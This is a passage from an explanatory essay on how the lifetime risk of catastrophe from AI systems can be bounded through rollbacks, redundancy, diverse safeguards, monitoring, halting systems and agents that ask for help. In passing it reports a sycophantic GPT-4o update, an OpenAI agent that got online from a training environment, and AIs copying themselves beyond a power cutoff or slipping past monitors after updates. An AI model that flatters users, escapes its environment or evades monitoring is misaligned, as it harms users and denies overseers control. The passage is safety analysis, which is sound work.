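The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

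The rollback worked because the problem was visible within days, and OpenAI still had the old version and could switch users back to it. A rollback is also a change with its own step hazard, and even this one took a day because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new problems.

Suppose a developer updates a model every 90 days, 1% of updates are unsafe, and an unsafe model has a 1% chance per day of causing a catastrophe. If each unsafe model stays in use until the next update, the risk of catastrophe over 400 updates, or about a century, is 91%. If the developer always reverts unsafe updates within four days, the risk is at most 15%. Noticing problems quickly can therefore greatly reduce the risk over a century, but catastrophe is still certain eventually if updates continue forever with the same odds.

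Retraining from a trusted checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, is riskier than reverting to it, because the retrained model is a new system with no record of use and may behave in ways nobody has seen. Developers who reuse the same data and training signals may also reproduce the fault they wanted to remove. OpenAI's rollback did not by itself correct the process that had produced the sycophantic model, so the company also added sycophancy tests to its release process and began revising how it uses feedback.

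### Limits of renewal

Restarting a system does not remove its design faults. Rebooting the Patriot would have reset the clock but left the faulty conversion in place, so the same error would have recurred after another 20 hours. If a design fault is just as likely to cause a catastrophe right after a restart as at any other time, restarting does not reduce the hazard. Frequent restarts can also delay a permanent fix by preventing the minor failures that would lead engineers to the fault.

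If the stored copy is flawed, every restoration brings back the same defect. The restorations therefore share a single risk, as do changes judged by the same flawed method. A 2% chance of a hidden defect adds at most 2 percentage points to the lifetime risk, however often the operator renews the system. Building a new copy each time would add a new risk with every renewal. Reusing one well-checked copy is therefore safer in the long run than repeatedly building new ones of the same quality, as long as the copy remains suitable for its task.

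A renewed system may not remain suitable, because renewal does not undo changes in its surroundings. Lindqvist gives the example of a tractor whose owner replaces the engine whenever it fails but does not maintain the rest. As the tractor wears out, new engines fail sooner. Similarly, an old AI model may face new kinds of attack, or work with other software that has changed since its training. For the system with perfect service every ten periods, the risk over 500 periods rises from 39% to 88% if changes in its surroundings raise the hazard by 5% from each cycle to the next.

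A rollback restores the system but not the things it has affected. OpenAI could return its users to the earlier GPT-4o within a day, but it couldn't undo decisions they had made on the sycophantic model's advice. An operator can restore an email agent's lost instruction, but can't recover the emails it deleted if no copy exists. Renewal therefore helps against an irreversible catastrophe only if it happens before the catastrophe does.

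## Redundant copies and common causes

Operators have time to repair a failed unit if a second one keeps working. Redundancy also helps with safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous events and their failures are independent, all three miss only one event in a million. Each extra safeguard divides the risk by another 100, so the number needed, like the number of tests in a gate, grows only as the logarithm of the safety required. But real safeguards are rarely independent.

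### Two units and a repair time

Suppose two units each fail at a rate λ, and a repair takes a time τ that is much shorter than 1/λ. Either unit can fail first, so first failures happen at a rate of 2λ. The chance that the other unit fails during the repair is about λτ. Both units are therefore out of action together at a rate of about

2λ × λτ = 2λ²τ.

If each unit fails 0.1 times a year on average and a repair takes seven days, the pair fails about 3.8 times per 10,000 years. Cutting the repair time to one day lowers this to 0.55. With a third unit and seven-day repairs, all three would fail together only about once in a million years.

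The repair time includes the time it takes to notice the failure, which can be long for a backup that nobody is using. If operators discover failures only at an annual inspection, both units fail in the same year about 90 times per 10,000 years.

Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, sets a similar condition for settlements in space. A settlement must detect, isolate and repair a fault before essential supplies run out, then rebuild its reserves before the next breakdown. If a wastewater plant is out of action for ten days in every 35, it has 25 days to process 35 days of waste, so it needs at least 1.4 times the normal capacity.

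Fast repair lowers the hazard of a redundant system, but the hazard stays constant over time. The pair with one-day repairs has a half-life of about 12,650 years, but it is still certain to fail eventually.

### How slowly the number of copies can grow

If the quality of the copies stays constant, lasting forever requires more and more of them. Eubanks's owner added a hard drive every year, but Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) proved in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the number of copies only has to grow as the logarithm of time.

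In their model, each copy has a probability µ of destruction in each period, independently of the others. The owner replaces every lost copy from a surviving one before the next period. With N(t) copies in period t, the hazard is µ^N(t), the chance of losing them all at once. Now let the owner add a copy each time the collection's age grows by a factor of a, so that N(t) = log_a t. Then

µ^N(t) = µ^(ln t/ln a) = 1/t^b, where b = ln(1/µ)/ln a.

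If a is less than 1/µ, then b is greater than 1, so the hazards have a finite sum. By the summability theorem, the chance of surviving forever is then positive, as long as the owner always has at least one copy. Rounding N(t) down to a whole number multiplies each hazard by at most 1/µ, so the sum stays finite. If a equals 1/µ, the hazard is 1/t and its sum is infinite. For copies with a 1% risk per period, adding one each time the age grows 100-fold is therefore just too slow, but adding one each time it grows 99-fold is fast enough.

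For a faster schedule, let the number of copies be 1 + log₁₀ t, rounded up, with the same 1% risk for each copy.

| Periods | Copies | Hazard per period | Total added to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2–10 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 11–100 | 3 | 1 in a million | 0.009% |
| 101–1,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0009% |

Each later row adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the lifetime risk is about 1.1%. The owner has seven copies at period one million and only 13 at period one trillion. Most of the risk comes from the first period, when there is just one copy. One more copy throughout would reduce the lifetime risk to about 0.011%.

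The owner also has to replace lost copies in every period. If each copy has a 1% chance µ of being lost in a period, seven copies without replacement have a 99.97% chance of all being gone after 1,000 periods. With replacement, that chance is one in 100 billion. On average, a share 1 − µ of the copies survives each period, so each survivor has to become about 1/(1 − µ) copies, or 1.01. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for the copying rate has µ in place of 1 − µ. This seems to be a slip, because it would require each survivor to become about 100 copies.

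Copying can also help when a hazard falls too slowly for its sum to be finite. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that two copies are enough if each copy's risk falls in proportion to 1/t, because the risk of losing both falls in proportion to 1/t². By the same arithmetic, it takes three copies if each copy's risk falls in proportion to 1/√t.

### When copies fail together

A common cause, such as a fire in the building that houses all the copies, can destroy them at once. If it has probability c per period, the hazard with N copies is

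c + (1 − c) × µ^N,

which can't fall below c. If c is one in 100,000, the risk over 100,000 periods is at least 63%, however many copies exist. In this table, each copy again has a 1% risk of its own.

| Copies | Risk over 100,000 periods, independent failures only | With a common cause of 1 in 100,000 per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 63% |
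| 7 | 1 in a billion | 63% |

An owner with three copies should therefore work on reducing the common-cause hazard before making a fourth. Over an endless horizon, total risk stays bounded only if the common-cause hazard has a finite sum, and extra copies don't reduce that sum.

Partial dependence is less serious. Suppose 90% of the copies would be lost together, for instance because they are in the same building, and the rest fail independently. By Sandberg and Armstrong's formula, 60 copies then give the same protection as seven independent ones. The number of copies still only has to grow as the logarithm of time, but ten times as fast. A large collection can also create new dangers, for example by attracting attackers.

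Some common causes come from the arrangement meant to protect the copies. A program that checks for lost copies may fail to notice a loss, or may replace good copies with corrupted ones. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent management systems that replace one another when they fail, with their number also growing as the logarithm of time. They expect outside common causes, and perhaps flaws in the arrangement itself, to set the limit eventually. Matter may also one day become too unstable to store information, which would destroy all the copies.

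### Different designs

Identical copies give no protection against a design fault. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, cites a method based on the observation that if an input makes one copy of a software component fail, it makes all the others fail too. Engineers therefore sometimes use design diversity, in which separate teams build different versions to do the same job.

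Separate development doesn't make failures independent. According to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, careful experiments have shown this repeatedly. One reason is that some situations are harder than others for every team. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two programs fails in 10% of the hard ones and never in the easy ones. Each program fails once in 1,000 situations overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. But even if the programs fail independently within the hard situations, the joint rate is

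1% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 10,000.

That is 100 times the independent figure, but still ten times better than one program alone. So diversity can be valuable even though nobody can calculate its benefit by multiplying the two failure rates. Airbus flight controls use diversity, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts that used it, despite a great deal of flying. They also describe a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330, which resulted from a poor method of filtering sensor data in software that had no diverse backup.

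### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose pairing a complex channel, A, with a much simpler one, B, that may be "perfect", meaning free of faults. Their example is the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was perfect. Regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so one could believably claim that it is perfect.

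The argument starts from a cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If the probability that A fails is p_A and the probability that B is imperfect is p_B, then

probability of failure on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

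The two channels no longer have to fail independently. But an assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B, and doubts about them may be connected. For example, a failure of A in testing might suggest that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby use a separate term, C, for such shared doubts and limit the risk to roughly C + p_A × p_B, where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's estimates. If C is one in 100,000, p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the risk is at most about two in 100,000 per demand.

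Improving the individual channels soon does little to reduce the total probability of failure. If p_A and p_B are both one in 10,000, their product is one in 100 million. But British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults, and setting C at that limit keeps the total above one in 100,000.

An incident in February 2005 shows why such caution is reasonable. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had plenty of fuel, but two of its engines flamed out because the tanks supplying them were empty. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks. Both had known faults, and the one in charge couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause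 failure.

The figure of two in 100,000 applies to a single demand. Compounding it over 100,000 demands would wrongly give a risk of 86%. If B is perfect and the channels share no fault, the system never fails, so its lifetime risk is at most C + p_B, or about 1%. This assumes that the hardware keeps working and that C covers only permanent faults. The risk from a recurring common cause, such as an earthquake that disables both channels, would still add up over time.

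This limit doesn't depend on channel A, so developers could keep modifying A without adding to the lifetime risk if they left B alone. The new versions of A would have to create no dangers that B can't handle and be unable to interfere with B. If developers also modified B, each new version of B could introduce a fault.

The drawback of a second channel is that it can act when there is no danger. A needless reactor shutdown usually only costs money, but some systems have no safe state to shut down into, so a needless shutdown can itself be dangerous.

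### Popov's criticism

Popov examined what an assessor would have to conclude from test results if they took Littlewood and Rushby's cautious assumption literally. Under that assumption, an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does. If A fails on a demand that B handles correctly, the assessor must therefore conclude that B is perfect and the system can never fail. If B fails even once, it is imperfect, and the assessor has to treat the pair as no safer than A alone.

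An assessor who records only whether the whole system failed would miss both effects. In one of Popov's examples, B fails once in 5,000 tests while A works every time. The whole system never fails, so this assessor becomes more confident that the system is perfect, even though the tests have shown that B is not.

Popov's criticism is a convincing warning about how to learn from failures. It weakens the original limit much less, because that limit needs only a worst case, not a realistic description of B. Popov also finds that the cautious assumptions still hold after tests in which neither channel fails. An assessor can therefore use these assumptions to set the limit and drop them once A has failed alone. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) considers a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". This is easier to believe but, like quasi-fault-free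 software, still leaves a hazard floor.

### Copies of AI models

Redundancy protects against catastrophes that require every copy to fail, but with AI agents, a single misbehaving copy may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one, the total risk is about 0.1% a year, and adding copies increases it. Extra copies reduce the risk only if they check one another, for instance if two must approve every dangerous action.

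Copies of the same model are poor checks on one another because they have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a vote among several copies can remove occasional slips, but not an error that the model makes consistently.

Different models should do better than copies of one model, but they can also share flaws. Suppose two models each approve 1% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same dangerous action about once in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's errors came from a shared flaw, both would approve about 11 in 10,000. Adding more models with that flaw can't bring the rate below 10 in 10,000. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so some shared flaws are likely.

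A better candidate for channel B is a simple, fixed safeguard, such as a device that cuts off an AI system's power or blocks payments above a set limit. As with the backup that stops a vehicle, engineers could plausibly verify such a device. It is harder to show that its single function blocks every route to catastrophe. Cutting the power doesn't stop an AI that has already copied itself to other computers, and a payment limit doesn't stop the AI from giving dangerous advice.

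### Whether error correction could keep goals stable

Copying preserves information much better than it preserves safe behaviour. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities or better across most kinds of work, would make it possible to store detailed goals without any loss. They think institutions run by AGI could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

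They argue that AGI would let a digital system represent complex values that people can't fully write down, that error correction would keep the digital record exact, and that copies in different places would protect it from local disasters.

Redundant copies can make data loss very unlikely, even over a billion years. If each bit of memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If a system instead stores every bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, an error gets through only when at least three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte of data, or eight million billion bits, would then have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a single error. Keeping copies at five sites would also protect the data from local accidents. If each site had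 a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and the owner replaced lost copies within a day, the chance of losing all five at once would be about 0.04% over a billion years.

These figures assume independent failures. Error correction wouldn't help if all the disks lost their magnetism together, or if a faulty program overwrote every copy. A fixed number of copies also leaves the same risk of failure each year, though the fivefold storage scheme has a half-life of about seven trillion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opponents could still end such an institution.

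A more serious objection is that an AI's goals may be mixed with everything else it has learned, rather than kept in a separate file that engineers can protect. The goals may then shift as the AI learns more, even if engineers keep a perfect copy of the original AI. Engineers could restart the original from time to time and have it judge its successors, much as Christiano suggests that earlier versions could monitor later ones. But the original might not understand what its successors were doing.

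An institution could also forbid any reasoning that might change its goals. One critic replied that new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely, so a system that refused to consider them might handle new dangers badly. Another critic objected that error correction works on stored bits and can't correct an AI's effects on the outside world. This is true of the codes themselves, but Finnveden and colleagues rely on competent AGI to deal with the world. Whether it would do so safely is a separate question.

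Error correction also preserves bad goals as well as it preserves good ones, and an institution that pursued a bad goal forever could itself be the irreversible loss of human control that Gan takes as the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first goals are disastrously wrong. Preserving them perfectly would prevent later drift but keep the lifetime risk at 10%. If people could correct half of the bad starts in time, and leaving the goals open to correction added a total drift risk of 2% over the whole future, the lifetime risk would be about 7%. But if that 2% risk recurred every century, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

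## Monitoring and asking for help

Operators can roll back a dangerous update or repair a broken safeguard only after somebody notices the problem, and monitoring shortens the time that takes. An AI agent can prevent some problems by asking a person what to do before it acts.

### A three-state model

Suppose a system is in one of three states: safe, dangerous but recoverable, or catastrophic. The dangerous state is a precursor to catastrophe, such as a disabled safeguard or an agent with access it should not have. A safe system enters this state at a rate λ. From there, operators catch and repair the problem at a rate μ, or it leads to catastrophe at a rate κ.

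In any short interval, the chances of catastrophe and repair are in the ratio κ to μ, so a dangerous state ends in catastrophe with probability κ/(κ + μ). Dangerous states begin about λ times a year, which gives

hazard ≈ λκ/(κ + μ).

This works well when dangerous states are much shorter than the time between them. The exact mean time to catastrophe for a system that starts safe is (λ + κ + μ)/(λκ).

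Suppose a system enters the dangerous state twice a year on average (λ = 2), and an unattended dangerous state leads to catastrophe after an average of one year (κ = 1). If operators take a day on average to catch and repair the problem, μ is 365 and the hazard is 2/366, or 0.55% a year.

| Average time to catch and repair | Hazard per year | Risk within 100 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.8% | 98% | 18 years |
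| One day | 0.55% | 42% | 127 years |
| One hour | 0.023% | 2.3% | 3,000 years |
| One minute | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 180,000 years |

Fast detection helps much less if the danger also develops fast. If a dangerous state leads to catastrophe after an average of one hour and operators also need an hour, half of these states end in catastrophe, and the half-life is about eight months. More capable AI systems may do serious damage more quickly, and monitoring would then have to speed up by the same factor to keep the hazard from rising.

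### How much faster detection must become

Every system in the table has a lifetime risk of 100%, because its hazard is constant. When μ is much larger than κ, the hazard is approximately λκ/μ. If λ and κ stay fixed, the total hazard is finite only if the sum of 1/μ over time is finite, so the detection rate μ must grow faster than in proportion to the system's age.

| Average delay in year n | Delay in year 100 | Risk within 100 years | Lifetime risk |
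|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 day | 42% | 100% |
| One day divided by n | 14 minutes | 2.8% | 100% |
| One day divided by n² | 9 seconds | 0.9% | 0.9% |

No operator can follow the last row forever, because the delay would have to be under a tenth of a second by year 1,000. Any minimum delay creates a hazard floor, though it may be very low. If the minimum is one second, the floor in this example is about one in 16 million per year, with a half-life of 11 million years.

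Making precursors rarer is a more realistic way to bound the lifetime risk. If detection always takes a day but their rate λ falls by 5% a year, the lifetime risk is about 10%. If detection takes at most an hour, the risk is about 0.5%. The yearly hazards add up to a finite total because precursors keep getting rarer, and faster detection reduces that total by lowering the starting hazard.

### Cases that the monitor misses

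So far the monitor has eventually detected every dangerous state. Suppose instead that it never detects 1% of them. With λ at 2, missed states arise at a rate of 0.02 a year and all of them end in catastrophe, so the hazard is at least 2% a year even if the monitor detects all the others instantly. That is almost 90 times the hazard when the monitor detects every dangerous state within an hour.

A slow second check can remove most of this risk. If an independent audit finds the missed problems after an average of 30 days, the hazard falls from about 2% to 0.17% a year. The audit helps because a missed problem in this example takes a year on average to become a catastrophe. It would do little about a problem that became a catastrophe in an hour.

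If precursors keep arising at the same rate, missing a fixed share of them also sets a floor on the hazard. If precursors instead become 5% rarer each year, but the monitor still misses 1% of them and there is no audit, the total hazard is finite but the lifetime risk is about 33%.

Developers do not know what share of problems their monitors miss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three ways the company evaluates its monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal activity, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the monitors. Like tests of gates, these need many cases. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent cases, that shows with 95% confidence only that it misses less than about 1% of problems like those in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness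 and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Detection delay and false alarms

The statistical theory of sequential change detection studies how quickly a monitor can notice a change for a given rate of false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that raised an alarm all the time would catch every problem immediately.

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The monitor receives a stream of readings, such as a suspicion score for each minute of an agent's work. For each reading it calculates ℓ, the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is from a dangerous system than from a safe one. It then updates a running total W:

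new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + ℓ).

While the system is safe, ℓ is negative on average, so W stays near zero. After a change for the worse, ℓ is positive on average and W climbs. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The average time between false alarms is then at least exp(b) readings, while the average delay in noticing a real change is roughly b/I, where I is the average of ℓ after the change. If G is the required average number of readings between false alarms, then

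delay ≈ ln(G)/I.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their average rises from 0 to 1 when an agent becomes dangerous. Then I is 1/2. If operators accept one false alarm a day, the delay is about 15 minutes. Allowing only one a year raises it to about 26 minutes.

So operators can have far fewer false alarms with a modest increase in delay, which matters when they watch many agents. With a million agents, one false alarm per agent per year would mean about 2,700 a day. If each agent's monitor instead raised one false alarm every million days, the total would be one a day, and the delay would still be only 42 minutes.

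The strength of the signal affects the delay more. If danger raises the average score by 0.5 instead of 1, I falls to a quarter and the delay quadruples. To keep speeding up detection, operators therefore have to get more informative readings or take them more often. Lowering the threshold alone soon produces an alarm for almost every reading.

False alarms can also cause delay. If alarms arrive at random and a team can investigate an average of 50 a day, then under the standard queueing formula each takes an average of 1/(50 − a) days to resolve, where a is the number of alarms per day. This is 2.4 hours at 40 alarms a day and 24 hours at 49. By raising more false alarms, a more sensitive monitor can slow the response to a real danger.

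Operators can reduce the team's workload by using several checks in sequence. Suppose one session in a million is dangerous, and each check flags 99% of dangerous sessions and 1% of safe ones. One check would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. If an alarm requires flags from all three of three checks with independent errors, there is only about one false alarm for every real one. But the three checks together miss 3% of dangerous sessions, compared with 1% for a single check.

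OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a sequence of this kind that the company uses. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

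### When the system outgrows its monitor

A monitor designed for one version of a system may fail on the next. In the CUSUM example, the monitor is designed for danger that raises the average score by 1, so it subtracts 0.5 from every reading to calculate ℓ. Suppose that after an update, danger raises the average by only 0.4. The average ℓ is then negative even when the system is dangerous, and W tends to fall back towards zero. The monitor set for one false alarm a year still raises an alarm eventually, through random fluctuations, but the average delay grows from 26 minutes to about 11 hours. If danger raises the average by only 0.2, the delay is about three weeks.

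An update can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. If it raises the average score of a safe system to 0.6, the same monitor produces a false alarm about every hour and a half. Operators would soon notice the extra alarms and adjust the monitor. They might not notice the opposite error, because the monitor raises no alarm either when it misses a problem or when there is no problem.

OpenAI designed many safeguards to check individual actions, which the system could allow, block or refer to the user. It found that these checks were no longer enough to track what a model was trying to do when it worked on its own for hours or days. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the model's work as a whole and can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

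Developers therefore have to test the monitor again after each update, using examples of how the new version misbehaves, which they may not have yet. This adds a step hazard to every change, even one that makes the system no more likely to enter a dangerous state. If an update raises the share of missed cases from 1% to 3%, the hazard in the earlier example rises from 2% to 6% a year.

Across the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute has tested before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). If this continues without better monitors to compensate, μ will fall or the missed share will grow, but keeping lifetime risk bounded requires the opposite.

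### Halting a system

The delay in the three-state model runs from the start of the danger to the moment the system can do no more harm. It includes the time needed to raise an alarm, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, Olivier (2026) also mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

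OpenAI has since built a central system that tracks the jobs its models perform across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system, or a person, marks a job for stopping and sends its identification number to Control Room.
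2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If not, the software refuses the request, and the model can produce nothing more for that job.

The 35-second delay occurs because the software may keep using temporarily stored permissions after a stop order. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs that use frontier models, and the company is extending it to others.

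Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests Control Room controls until it is working again. A fault in the halting system then delays research instead of leaving models running without a working stop. Without this rule, a single Control Room failure could disable the stop for every job at once.

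Halting is now a small part of the delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the halt accounts for roughly 1% of a delay of about an hour. Halving the time for alerts and decisions would almost halve the hazard, while making the halt instant would hardly change it.

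The rule for unresolved alarms matters more than the last few seconds. In the queueing example, more false alarms left real dangers unaddressed for longer. If operators pause every job whose alarm is still unresolved after 30 minutes, more false alarms interrupt more research but don't add to that delay. This protection depends on staff following the rule even when pauses become frequent and expensive.

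Like cutting an AI system's power, stopping a model's output does not stop programs that it has already started on outside computers.

### Learning by asking for help

Monitoring responds after a system has entered a dangerous state. A system that asks for help when unsure may avoid entering that state. But a system that always asks is of little use, and one that never asks must learn by trial and error, which does not work when an error is irreversible.

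Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent needs to ask. At each of T steps, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise

s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T,

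which is the survival formula with each hazard subtracted from 1. The agent never learns these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Ordinary theories of learning add up scores instead, and an agent succeeds if its average loss per step tends to zero. That standard is too weak here. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has a low average error, but if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, it will almost certainly cause one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added risk, which is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, to tend to zero.

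They prove that no agent can always achieve this while rarely asking for help. In an environment like the one in their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 at its centre. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in the others.

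An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the cumulative hazard H is at least about 11, and the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of survival. The mentor knows every safe action and is certain to survive.

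With a suitable number of sections, the same argument applies to any agent that asks for help on a share of steps that tends to zero as T grows. In the worst case, the agent's chance of catastrophe tends to 1.

### When rare questions are enough

The agent can do much better if the environment has some structure. Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the added risk and the share of steps spent asking tend to zero as T grows. It depends on these assumptions:

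- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.
- **The mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.** The mentor follows a fixed policy, and the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes it. The set must not be so flexible that it can fit any pattern of answers.
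- **Situations are not too concentrated, or the set of policies is simpler still.** The agent can cope with situations chosen by an adversary if the set meets a stricter limit on complexity, called a finite Littlestone dimension. Under the weaker limit, a finite VC dimension, each situation must come from a distribution that does not put too much weight on any small region.

The environment in the impossibility proof satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because every new section can have its own rule.

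In this method, the agent keeps a weight for each possible policy. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer. At other times, it picks a policy according to these weights and looks at the action it proposes. If the mentor has already taken that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do.

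The random questions make mistakes rare, and the similarity check makes each mistake cheap. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the greatest cost of one. For situations described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues show that it is at most proportional to

T^(−1/(2n + 1)) × ln T,

while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). With n at 1, the share of steps spent asking falls roughly as T^(−1/6), so a run has to be 64 times longer to halve it.

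These limits are weak for complicated environments. If n is 10, the limit on added risk does not begin to fall until T passes about 1.3 billion, and a realistic description of an AI agent's situation would need far more than ten numbers. The method may do better than its limit, but it is very slow to run because it has to keep a weight for every policy in a list. For a million steps and a complexity of 10, that list could have about 10⁵⁴ entries. The method is best understood as a proof that the goal is possible under these assumptions.

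The agent must also know T in advance, so the result covers a finite horizon, which can be of any length. An operator could extend it to an endless horizon by running the method in stages, each twice as long as the last. When n is 1, and ignoring the logarithm, the limit on added risk falls by about 21% from each stage to the next, so the limits for all the stages sum to about five times the first. The sum is also finite for larger n. The operator can make the total as small as desired by making the first stage long enough, if the same assumptions hold forever.

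### The mentor's own hazard

The guarantee limits the agent's risk only relative to the mentor's. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, they have a 37% chance of avoiding one over a million steps. An agent that adds one percentage point to the total risk has a 36% chance. Over an endless horizon, both chances are zero, so the agent adds no risk even though catastrophe is certain.

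Plaut and colleagues accept this. They think developers should use such agents for high-stakes work only with a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. For lifetime risk to stay bounded, the mentor's own hazards must also have a finite sum. But human supervisors make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, and their judgement may get worse as the systems' work becomes harder to understand. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts, and that the agent reliably asks when the method requires it. Developers would have to establish that a trained model reliably asks, because nobody programmed its behaviour directly.

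An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could do so by achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. Each action can now change which situations the agent can reach later, there may be infinitely many situations, and nobody resets the agent after an error.

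Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot learn which is better by trying them, because its first choice is final. Under some earlier theories, an agent that chose badly would still count as successful, because it then does as well as anyone could from its new position. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent originally started, so the agent's early errors count against it.

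Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero. An early catastrophe that ended all reward would remove a fixed share of the total, so the added chance of one must also tend to zero. Progress is again slow in complicated environments. When n is 10, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The mentor need not be perfect at the task, but the agent is still measured against the mentor even if the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe.

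## Whether the hazard from AI could fall fast enough

The case for a bounded lifetime risk depends on what could make the hazard fall, and economists have modelled two possible causes. Society could buy more safety as it grows wealthier, and researchers could learn more about how to make AI safe.

### Growth and spending on safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology. If society passes through a range of technology levels twice as fast, it spends half as long in that range and adds half as much to the cumulative hazard H. Faster progress along the same path therefore never raises the lifetime risk. Permanent stagnation fixes the hazard at a positive level, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs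 of the past century again.

This simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a choice about safety. Let A be the most that society could consume and x the share that it does consume. It gives up the rest to reduce risk, for instance by paying for safety measures or banning dangerous technologies. The hazard is

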